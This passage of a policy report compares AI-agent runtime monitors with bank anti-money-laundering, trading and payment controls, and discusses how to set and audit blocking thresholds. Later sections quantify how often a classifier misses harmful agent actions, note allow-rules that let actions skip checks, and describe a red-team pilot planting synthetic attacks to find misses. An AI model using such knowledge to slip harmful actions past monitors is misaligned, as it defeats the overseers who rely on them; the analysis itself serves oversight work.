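The gap could come from how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, a session looked suspicious because the classifier had just blocked something in it. They could also have flagged more harmless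 sessions in manual mode, which would hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

Anthropic found the gap at every level of severity, but this doesn't rule out such a bias, because extra harmless sessions among those flagged in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage at every level.

Users also choose their mode based on the task. The Gusto engineer turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore have had more chances to cause production-level damage. If they involved production systems 2.6 times as often as auto mode sessions, this alone could explain the gap.

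The manual group probably wasn't purely manual either. About half of command-line users had allow-rules, so many commands in those sessions may have run without anyone approving them. The group's results are therefore a fair picture of how people use manual mode, which matters for choosing a default, but a poor guide to how well a careful reviewer would do. Anthropic also gives no figure for sessions that bypassed all checks, so the comparison can't show how much harm people avoid by switching from bypass mode to auto mode.

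### Evidence of business pressure

Public evidence shows that vendors consider productivity and complaints when they design and retune monitors, but not that any vendor has set an agent monitor's threshold to meet a sales or usage target. Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, which list commercial benefits alongside safety results without revealing which determined the companies' decisions. U.S. Bank's alert caps came to light through internal memos that emerged in a government case, so the lack of similar documents about agent vendors is weak evidence either way.

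The biology classifier is the best-documented case of release timing affecting a threshold, and in this case the timing made the safeguard stricter. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The earlier release led to mistaken blocks for biology users, and Anthropic loosened the safeguard once it had a better classifier.

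The nearest thing to a public target for agent monitors is OpenAI's way of measuring usability. Trębacz and colleagues report how often the reviewer approves requests that users had approved themselves, and they continue to track rejections, delays and user overrides. Their article doesn't state the lowest approval rate, or the lowest share of dangerous actions stopped, that OpenAI would have accepted before releasing the product.

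## What financial regulators have required

US anti-money-laundering rules govern how a bank chooses its thresholds, staffs its reviews and records its changes, but they don't limit the share of its alerts that may be false or the share of suspicious customers it may miss. New York proposed a ban on loosening a monitor to save staff time, then dropped it, and in 2026 federal regulators began to relax their own expectations. Rules for stock trading and online payments are closer to what an agent monitor does, and the EU's payment rules do include a permitted rate.

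### What examiners look for

According to FinCEN's (2026) summary, federal law requires a bank's anti-money-laundering program to have internal controls, independent testing, a person in charge and staff training. The detail on monitoring comes from the FFIEC's manual, which guides examiners but is not law.

According to the FFIEC manual's overview, *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a bank's monitoring thresholds "should enable management to detect unusual activity". Managers should "document and be able to explain" the thresholds and why they suit the bank's risks. The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve any changes, and someone independent should check that the system detects suspicious activity. The bank should also have enough staff for its risks and transaction volume.

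The FFIEC addresses alert caps in its examination procedures, telling examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". In 2007, a U.S. Bank employee had used almost the same words to describe how the bank was tailoring its alerts to staffing. Because the guidance says "solely", a bank can still take the cost of a review into account.

Examiners also check for unusual activity that the monitoring system missed. They pick a sample of accounts, read two to three months of statements, and see whether the system flagged any unusual activity they find. The manual sets no pass mark, and a small sample is unlikely to include a missed account when such accounts are rare. If the bank had missed suspicious activity in 1 account in 1,000, a random sample of 50 would include one of those accounts only about 5% of the time. Examiners improve their chances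 by choosing riskier accounts.

If a bank reviews an alert, follows an established process and wrongly decides not to file a report, examiners should criticize it only when the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This tolerance applies only to decisions the bank made, so it does not protect a bank when its threshold prevented an alert.

Regulators have good reasons not to set a permitted error rate. A limit on false alerts would treat businesses unfairly, since the share of alerts that lead to a report varies widely between parts of a bank. A bank could also meet the limit by raising its thresholds and missing more crime. A limit on misses would be more useful, but nobody knows how many launderers a bank has as customers. Without either limit, a bank can't be sure in advance that its threshold is acceptable, which gives it another reason to keep useless alerts.

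### New York's attempt to ban tuning

In December 2015, the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) proposed a binding rule on monitoring, known as Part 504, after investigations found weaknesses at banks it supervised. According to an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule*, some of the rule's requirements went well beyond what was explicit in federal guidance.

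The proposed text of NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* would have barred an institution from altering its program "to avoid or minimize filing suspicious activity reports", or because it "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts".

The second ban describes what U.S. Bank and Wachovia had done, but it would also have prohibited sensible changes. In an earlier example, a bank could remove 400 of its 1,000 alerts and lose only one of 50 reports. Doing this because its investigators were overworked would have broken the proposed rule, even if they then spent the time on better alerts. Lawyers read the ban this way. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) concluded that it would have stopped institutions from adjusting their systems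 in response to large numbers of false positives. Karp (2016), chairman of the law firm Paul, Weiss, called it a "tuning" prohibition.

NYDFS published the final rule on June 30, 2016, without the clause. It softened several other requirements too.

| Subject | Proposed rule, 2015 | Final rule, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the program | Banned if the purpose was to file fewer reports, or if the reason was a lack of staff to review alerts | No ban, but the institution must document any material improvements it needs and plans |
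| Listed features, such as testing | Required | Required "to the extent they are applicable" |
| Software that checks payments against sanctions lists | "Adequate to capture" prohibited transactions | "Reasonably designed to identify" them |
| Yearly certification | Signed by the chief compliance officer | Signed by the directors or by one or more senior officers |

The change to sanctions checks matters because the proposed wording came close to requiring banks to catch every prohibited payment. WilmerHale describes that wording as an apparent strict liability standard, under which a bank could be at fault for any prohibited payment it let through, however good its software.

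Dropping the ban on tuning did not make it acceptable for a bank to cap its alerts to suit its staffing. The final text, which the legal website Justia reproduces, still requires thresholds "designed to detect potential money laundering", enough funding to run a compliant program, and policies to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". A bank that capped its alerts to suit its staff would probably violate these duties if it was missing suspicious activity. The regulator now has to show that the program is poorly designed, funded or controlled, whereas under the proposal the bank's reason for a change would have been enough to show a violation.

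This seems a better rule for honest tuning, but it depends on someone checking what the threshold misses. Part 504 requires testing before and after a system goes live and ongoing analysis of the thresholds, but it doesn't specifically require testing below them.

Part 504 covers banks with a New York charter, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters, but not federally chartered banks. The OCC supervised U.S. Bank, Wachovia and TD Bank's US bank, so the rule would not have applied to them directly.

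### The 2026 guidance on models

In 2011, US banking regulators issued general guidance on statistical models, which include software that scores customers by risk. In 2021, they added a statement on how the guidance applied to systems that detect money laundering. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance and rescinded the statement.

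The new definition of a model in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. That would leave out much of what banks use to find money laundering, including many fixed alert rules, such as one that flags every cash deposit above a set amount. But a rule with a badly chosen limit can miss as much crime as a model with a badly chosen score cutoff.

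The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore does not cover language models that review a bank's alerts or check the actions of its AI agents. The agencies said they planned to request information on how banks use these systems. Until the agencies issue more specific guidance, banks should rely on their broader risk management, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

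Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standard. The OCC says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though Orrick notes that the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models.

Supporters of the change argue that the old guidance had become a burden. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC (2026) presents the new version as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden, and FinCEN says that treating money-laundering systems like other bank models may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted". Heavy validation can also prolong false positives, because a bank may keep a rule it knows to be useless if a small change to a threshold needs months of paperwork. The 2021 statement partly addressed this by giving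 banks flexibility to update their systems quickly, but the agencies rescinded it without a replacement.

The new guidance is probably weakest on independence, where it states that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests because the people who ran the program also had to find staff to handle the results. A reviewer who reported to someone else could have kept testing.

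### FinCEN's proposal to narrow enforcement

FinCEN published a separate proposal on April 10, 2026, to rewrite its requirements for anti-money-laundering programs. A bank would first have to establish a program reasonably designed for its risks, and then maintain it by carrying it out "in all material respects".

FinCEN accepts that a bank can't find and report every illicit transaction, and that a program can be effective "without preventing every minor instance" of misuse. The FFIEC manual already contains almost the same statement as the first point. The larger change is that once a bank has properly established its program, regulators could take significant action over how it carries the program out only for "significant or systemic failures". This limit would not protect a bank whose program was badly designed. The banking agencies would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before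 taking a significant supervisory action and consider its views.

Like the existing rules, the proposal sets no number for what counts as significant. FinCEN's examples include monitoring systems "failing to capture material volumes or types of transactions" and controls that staff no longer carry out properly because resources have become inadequate. TD Bank, which left most of its transactions unmonitored, would almost certainly still face action under the proposal.

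U.S. Bank's conduct would be harder to detect. FinCEN expects banks to learn of problems through independent tests, examiners' comments, staff concerns and backlog reports. A cap on alerts prevents a backlog from forming, so backlog reports would not reveal the problem. Staff at U.S. Bank raised concerns, but managers withheld them from the regulator. BakerHostetler's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) mentions a separate FinCEN proposal to pay whistleblowers. That proposal might therefore do more to expose such a cap than any backlog report.

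The proposal would give banks a legal basis for reducing false positives. A bank would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, so it could raise a threshold that produces hundreds of useless alerts on low-risk accounts, as long as its risk assessment supported the change. Banks had asked for this protection. When FinCEN published an earlier version in 2024, commenters feared that examiners might penalise banks for moving resources away from low-risk customers, and several asked FinCEN to make clear that an effective program need not be perfect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also criticised supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

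The main risk is that banks will use this freedom to cut costs and describe the result as risk-based. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that look compliant but fail to detect crime, and examiners would check whether a bank's spending matches its risk assessment. But the bank writes that assessment, so it can justify a high threshold with a low estimate of risk. BakerHostetler quotes FinCEN as saying auditors should not substitute their own "subjective judgment" for the bank's. An auditor would need evidence, such as a below-threshold test, to challenge a threshold as too high.

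FinCEN also promises that banks will face no extra risk of significant action solely for experimenting responsibly with new technology, including machine learning and generative AI. This could help a bank replace rules that produce many false positives with something more accurate. Together with the new model guidance, however, it means regulators encourage banks to use generative AI to detect crime but give them no specific guidance on how to test it.

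The rule was still only a proposal on October 26, 2026, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Three banking agencies proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. FinCEN has suggested giving institutions 12 months to comply once the rule is final, so the requirements are unlikely to apply before late 2027. Enforcement has continued in the meantime. In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

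### Wrongly closed accounts

For a long time, regulators punished banks for missing crime and left the cost of false positives to the banks. That has begun to change because customers can also lose their accounts over false positives, for instance after a bank files several reports about them to protect itself.

In August 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning closing or refusing accounts for political or other improper reasons. FinCEN says its proposal would support that order by helping to ensure that banks base account closures on real risks and relevant facts. The proposal encourages banks to judge customers individually rather than drop whole categories of them. In a 2020 law, Congress had already told regulators to consider access to banking for people who lack it when they set standards for these programs.

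On September 2, 2026, five federal agencies explained what a bank may tell a customer. A bank still can't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). But according to Morrison Foerster, it may say that a delay, restriction or closure could relate to suspected fraud, and it may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. A short conversation like this could clear up many false alerts. The agencies did not change the law, but some banks may have been more cautious than it required.

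None of these measures limits the number of wrongful closures or requires a bank to count them. Suppose 1 false alert in 100 leads to a wrongly closed account, which costs the customer $1,000. Each false alert would then cost customers $10 on average, on top of the roughly $42 the bank spends reviewing it. The bank sees the $42 in its budget but has little reason to measure the $10. A policy against debanking may make banks more careful about closing accounts without changing the thresholds that produce the alerts.

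### Limits that block trades

Trading rules resemble agent monitoring more closely because they require brokers to block some orders before they reach the market. Under the US market access rule, described earlier, a broker must control its preset limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets similar requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm's system must block an order before it reaches the market if its price is outside a set range or if it is unusually large. The firm must also limit the number of messages it sends to a trading venue and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. If an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Claude Code's limit on refusals is similar, but it counts blocked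 actions instead of completed ones, so an agent that repeats a harmful action without being blocked would never reach the limit.

The EU rule also covers mistaken blocks by letting a firm release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must check the release and a designated person must authorise it. Codex's one-time retry is also limited to a single case, whereas an allow-rule exempts every later command of the same type.

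Neither set of trading rules prescribes specific limits or a maximum number of legitimate orders a firm may block. Each firm chooses limits that suit its business and must justify them. This works better for trading than it would for most agent actions, because an order's price and size are easy to measure. A comparable rule for agents could cap the number of files an agent may delete or machines it may shut down without approval, but checking that number would not establish whether the user wanted those files deleted.

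### A permitted fraud rate

EU payment law sets a permitted error rate. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 generally requires a payment firm to verify an online payer in two independent ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The firm may skip this check if it judges the payment low-risk through real-time analysis and its overall fraud rate is low enough. Firms with lower fraud rates can exempt larger payments.

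| Largest payment without the extra check | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type, measured over 90 days. A firm that exceeds its limit must tell its regulator, and after two consecutive quarters above the limit it must stop using that exemption. The US rate of online debit card fraud given earlier, which is above 0.19%, would be too high for a firm to use even the €100 exemption for cards.

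This approach gives a firm a commercial reason to catch fraud, since better detection lets it interrupt fewer honest customers. It also ties the number of interruptions to measured harm. An agent's owner could copy it by letting the agent take small, reversible actions without approval while measured losses stayed below a limit, and requiring approval again if they exceeded it.

But a firm can also meet the limit by declining more honest payments. Suppose it handles €100 million in card payments, including €70,000 of fraud, a rate of 0.07%. If it declines €1 million of those payments because they look risky, and €11,000 of that is fraud, its rate falls to just under 0.06% and it qualifies for the €250 exemption. The other €989,000 it declined was honest payments, which the fraud rate does not count. A limit on harm therefore needs a separate measure of mistaken blocks.

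The EU can set such a limit because cardholders usually notice and report fraudulent payments. Money launderers don't report their own crimes, and a user may not discover for months that an agent deleted the wrong file. An owner who wanted to tie an agent's freedom to a measured rate of harm would first need a reliable way to find the harm that the monitor let through.

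## What AI laws and guidance ask of agent monitors

No law written for AI sets a limit comparable to the fraud rate that EU rules permit for payments. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems from December 2027, but it sets no error rate and does not cover most agents. Singapore has published the most detailed official advice on monitoring agents, but all of it is either voluntary or not yet in effect. For a bank's agent, older rules on payments, trading and IT changes currently matter more than regulators' publications on AI.

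### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies technical standards before the duties apply.

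The Act sorts systems by their use, not by the damage their commands could do. An agent that ranks job applicants is covered, while one that deletes old branches for a programmer generally isn't, even if it could wipe a company's database.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to notice unexpected behavior, override the output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They may not press the button in time, since an agent can delete a database in seconds. A runtime monitor that escalates risky actions to a person could help a provider comply, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

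Article 14 also says that overseers must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since people stopped few dangerous commands in the approval experiment described earlier. A provider could arguably comply by warning overseers about the bias, without measuring how many harmful actions they catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility is divided unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many prompts each person must review.

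Article 26 comes closest to a staffing duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes, but the article doesn't specify a number. Article 14 specifies one only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

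High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months and monitor the systems while they are in use. An auditor might see from these logs that the number of agent actions blocked had halved on a certain date. But these duties don't specifically require deployers to record that they changed a threshold, or why.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Buyers could compare these figures only if providers used similar tests, because one monitor's error rates can differ widely between tests, as auto mode's did.

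### Singapore's advice on agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses agents. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and for unusual ones, such as opening a database unrelated to the task. Because people can't continuously oversee everything an agent does, it also recommends automated monitoring that raises alerts when, for example, an agent repeats a tool call too often. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed the alert.

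The framework also suggests denying actions by default when the approval system fails, which is cautious but causes mistaken blocks. If the approval system were down 1% of the time and requests were spread evenly, the software would block 1% of harmless requests for that reason alone, more than twice the rate Anthropic reports for its classifier.

IMDA recommends checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it doesn't prove carelessness, and the framework sets no threshold for what counts as too low. These indicators are designed to detect reviewers who allow too much. To find out whether a monitor blocks too much, its owner would have to count something else, such as the blocks that a person later reverses.

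The framework's advice on managing changes comes closest to a rule about thresholds. It advises organisations to decide in advance which events trigger a review, and to match the review to the risk. Changes to a prompt may need only a light review, while "autonomy adjustments" may need a full one. Raising a monitor's threshold lets the agent do more on its own, so it seems to count as an autonomy adjustment. But when the monitor is a language model, its owner can also loosen it by editing its instructions, and that edit could be treated as a prompt change that needs only a light review.

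In one of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that caps the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits and records it in a tamper-proof log. It should therefore be difficult to raise the cap without leaving a record. Such a limit is easier to set as a sum of money than as a risk score, because a director can't readily tell which payments would get through if the score threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

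### What financial supervisors have said

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the expectations on life-cycle controls and firms' capabilities take effect a year later. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan (2026), *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

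The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) guidelines on AI risk management are supervisory expectations, not legislation, and they leave firms much discretion. The November 2025 draft covered testing, monitoring, change management and adequate capacity, all in proportion to the risk, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Under that draft, firms would decide which changes were significant enough to require validating a system again, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. Firms remain accountable for AI they get from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys its monitor is therefore accountable for the results even if the vendor sets the threshold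 for blocking actions.

MAS has also published a description of Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which closely resembles a runtime monitor and was developed by MAS with banks and technology firms. Under SAFR, an institution would assess an agent's proposed action before the action runs, send some actions to a person and record each decision. Firms have applied it to payments that agents make within preset mandates, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. But SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes.

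On November 19, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, saying there were too few safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that MAS plans a protocol that would help banks establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. This could help banks stop an agent that has no permission to pay anyone, but they still would not know whether the customer wanted a particular payment within the agent's limits.

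US banking regulators left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask banks how they monitor and test agents, because examiners can raise any matter that affects a bank's safety and soundness. That is probably right, but it gives banks little idea of what answer would satisfy examiners. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

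International bodies have asked for more control over agents but have not set binding rules. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, whose members include authorities from all three countries, called for tighter controls on agents in finance. It warned that risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes runtime assurance and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. It describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

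### A payment agent blocked 50 times a day

Suppose a bank's agent sends 10,000 payments a day for business customers, and its monitor wrongly blocks 50 of them. Each mistaken block costs the bank $20 in staff time, or $1,000 a day. The bank then raises the threshold for blocking, and mistaken blocks fall to 10 a day.

The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply to this change, even after December 2027, because Annex III does not list making payments as a high-risk use. They could apply if the agent also assessed customers' credit. The bank would then have to monitor the agent and keep its logs. An unplanned change that affected the agent's compliance could also require a new assessment.

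The strongest duty on an EU bank comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which isn't specific to AI and has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to record, test and approve changes to their IT systems, including changes to security settings. Changing a monitor's threshold almost certainly counts. But the law doesn't require the test to measure how many harmful payments the new threshold lets through, so a bank might check only that the software still works. The bank must report major incidents to its regulator, but not routine changes.

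| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must the bank test the change? | Must it document the change? | Must it report the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, not yet applicable, and probably doesn't cover this agent | No | No | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding law, in force | Yes, but not specifically for misses | Yes | No |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | Probably, if the bank considers the change significant | Probably | No |
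| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Recommends a review that matches the risk | Recommends version control | No |
| SAFR | Voluntary industry framework | No | Covers decisions on actions, not specifically threshold changes | No |
| US guidance on models | In force, but excludes agents | No | No | No |

Other financial rules might reveal the consequences of the change. An EU bank would have to tell its regulator if its fraud rate rose above the limit for an exemption, but by then customers or the bank would already have lost money. If the agent placed stock orders instead of making payments, the preset trading limits described earlier would also apply to those orders.

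### Whether the law should regulate thresholds

It makes sense to let firms choose their own thresholds because no single figure would suit both an agent that tidies files and one that controls a computing cluster. Under the cost rule described earlier, the right thresholds for these two agents can differ by a factor of thousands. Firms in Singapore also prefer discretion. Tan reports "strong support" for a principles-based approach among respondents to MAS's consultation, though most firms would presumably favor rules that constrain them less.

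A fixed cap on the false positive rate would also be easy to game. The bank's monitor wrongly blocks 50 of about 10,000 harmless payments, or 0.5%. If the law capped the rate at 0.25%, the bank could meet the cap by routing another 10,000 harmless balance checks through the monitor, even though it would still wrongly block the same 50 payments. A firm could also game a cap on misses by choosing an easy test.

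The case for some minimum duty is that the firm doesn't bear all the losses. The higher threshold saves the payment bank $800 a day. If it also lets through one more harmful payment every ten days, at an average cost of $20,000, it causes $2,000 of losses a day, more than it saves. But if customers and others bear three quarters of those losses, the bank loses only $500 a day and still gains $300 a day overall.

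Those customers can't see the threshold, so they can't object or move to a more careful bank. They may also struggle to recover their money. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the US research organisation FinRegLab, says that responsibility and liability for agents' errors still need to be clarified. Making banks clearly liable for every loss would give them a reason to choose the better threshold themselves, but only for harm that someone notices and can trace to the agent.

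A law could require firms to keep evidence about a monitor's blocking threshold without telling them where to set it. When a firm loosened a monitor that protects outsiders, it would record the old and new settings, the reason, and the expected effect on misses and mistaken blocks. It would then review some of the actions the old setting would have blocked. An auditor or regulator could inspect the results without the firm having to publish its threshold, since publishing it might help fraudsters. Recording mistaken blocks matters because customers also suffer when a bank delays their legitimate payments.

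The payment bank would have to review every newly allowed payment for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful payment, if these arrive at random. At 40 payments a day and $20 per review, this would cost about $24,000, which is as much as the change saves in a month. A large bank that expects to keep the new threshold for years can afford that, but the cost would discourage a small firm that adjusts its monitor every week from making useful corrections.

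A law could reduce the burden by exempting small changes, but firms might then split a large change into small ones. If only changes that cut blocks by at least 10% required a review, a firm could make ten successive cuts of 5% and end up with about 40% fewer blocks without a review. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the total change since the last setting that the firm had tested.

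## How to measure what a monitor lets through

A firm that tests a new setting has to count both mistaken blocks and misses, and mistaken blocks are much easier to count. A user whose agent gets stuck on a mistaken block knows at once and may complain. When a monitor lets a harmful action through, the user may find out months later or never.

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and has the error rates Anthropic reported in March. It makes about 4,000 mistaken blocks and misses 17 harmful actions. If users report 1 in 20 of the mistaken blocks and notice 1 in 5 of the misses, the team receives about 200 complaints about blocks and three or four about missed harmful actions. The team then loosens the monitor, which halves the mistaken blocks and doubles the misses. Total complaints fall by almost half, to about 107. A team that judges the monitor by complaints will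 think it has improved, and may loosen it again.

The 17% miss rate may be too low for a similar reason. The 52 harmful actions in Anthropic's test were all ones that someone had noticed. If unnoticed harmful actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

### Why a random sample finds so little

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 17% of those. It then lets through about 1 harmful action for every 59,000 actions it checks. If a team reviews 3,000 allowed actions at random and finds nothing harmful, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.1% of allowed actions are harmful. For a sample with no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions reviewed. Here the limit is almost 60 times the true rate. Even if the monitor never blocked anything, the team would find nothing harmful in a sample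 of this size 74% of the time.

The team would have to review about 176,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, which would take over 2,900 hours at a minute each. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in safety tests of language models, where the number of runs that people must label is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A sample of 2,000 runs typically contains no failures, which isn't enough to estimate the rate.

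Random sampling works much better for mistaken blocks. A team that reviews 300 randomly chosen blocks can estimate the share that were mistakes to within about 6 percentage points.

### Reviewing actions just below the threshold

A team can find more misses per hour by reviewing the actions that the monitor almost blocked. Banks do this with alerts. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists testing above and below the threshold among the methods that banks commonly use. U.S. Bank's own tests showed that the method can uncover a lot of missed activity. For agents it is still a proposal, and the steps would be:

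1. Record the risk score of every action the monitor allows.
2. Draw a random sample of the actions that scored just below the threshold, and mix in a few that scored just above it.
3. Give them to reviewers without the scores or the monitor's decisions.
4. Compare the share that reviewers find harmful with the threshold from the cost rule, c / (c + L).

If a mistaken block costs $50 and a missed harm costs $5,000, the monitor should block these actions when more than about 1% of them are harmful. A team that reviews 299 of them and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 1%. If a mistaken block costs only 50 cents, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%, and the team would need to review about 30,000 actions and find none harmful to be equally confident. The test is therefore most practical where mistaken blocks are expensive.

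Claude Code's classifier doesn't give a score, but its two stages can be used instead to identify the actions it almost blocked, which are those that the fast filter flags and the careful check then clears. At Anthropic's error rates, a million actions with 100 harmful ones would include about 81,000 of these near-blocks, and about 10 of them would be harmful. The other 7 harmful actions that the classifier missed would be among the roughly 915,000 that the filter allowed straight away. A reviewer would have to look at about 7,800 actions to find a miss in the first group and about 139,000 in the second. These figures are rough because they depend on the 52 test cases.

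One bank in Hong Kong already checks a group like this. According to the HKMA, the bank uses a machine-learning model to dismiss low-risk alerts, has staff check a sample of the dismissed alerts, and tracks the percentage that the model wrongly dismissed.

Below-threshold testing can't find harmful actions that received a very low score. It also can't find those that were never scored because an exemption or allow-rule let them through, like the exempt file edits in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. A team should therefore sample exempt actions separately.

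A team can cover low scores too by sampling from the whole range but taking more from the suspicious end. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the items into groups and, within each group, samples each item with a probability that depends on a score such as the model's uncertainty. It then corrects for the uneven sampling, so an item ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts for a tenth as much.

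In a test on images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones. On credit card defaults, 500 labels chosen this way were equivalent to only about 710 random ones. The rarest errors in the data sets tested occurred in 0.44% of cases, about 260 times as often as the misses in the example above, so the gain for agent monitors is unknown. It would be small if most misses had low scores.

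### Planting dangerous actions

A team can create harmful actions and count how many the monitor allows, rather than search for rare real ones. With 500 planted actions and a miss rate of 17%, the estimate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Of the methods described here, this one has the most evidence for agents.

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, on a two-week pilot of this kind. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that auto mode missed. After Anthropic gave the classifier the extra information described earlier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

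The separate set matters because a team can easily fix the cases it has seen without improving the monitor on others. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the figures for it imply a new rate of about 8%, slightly worse than the published average.

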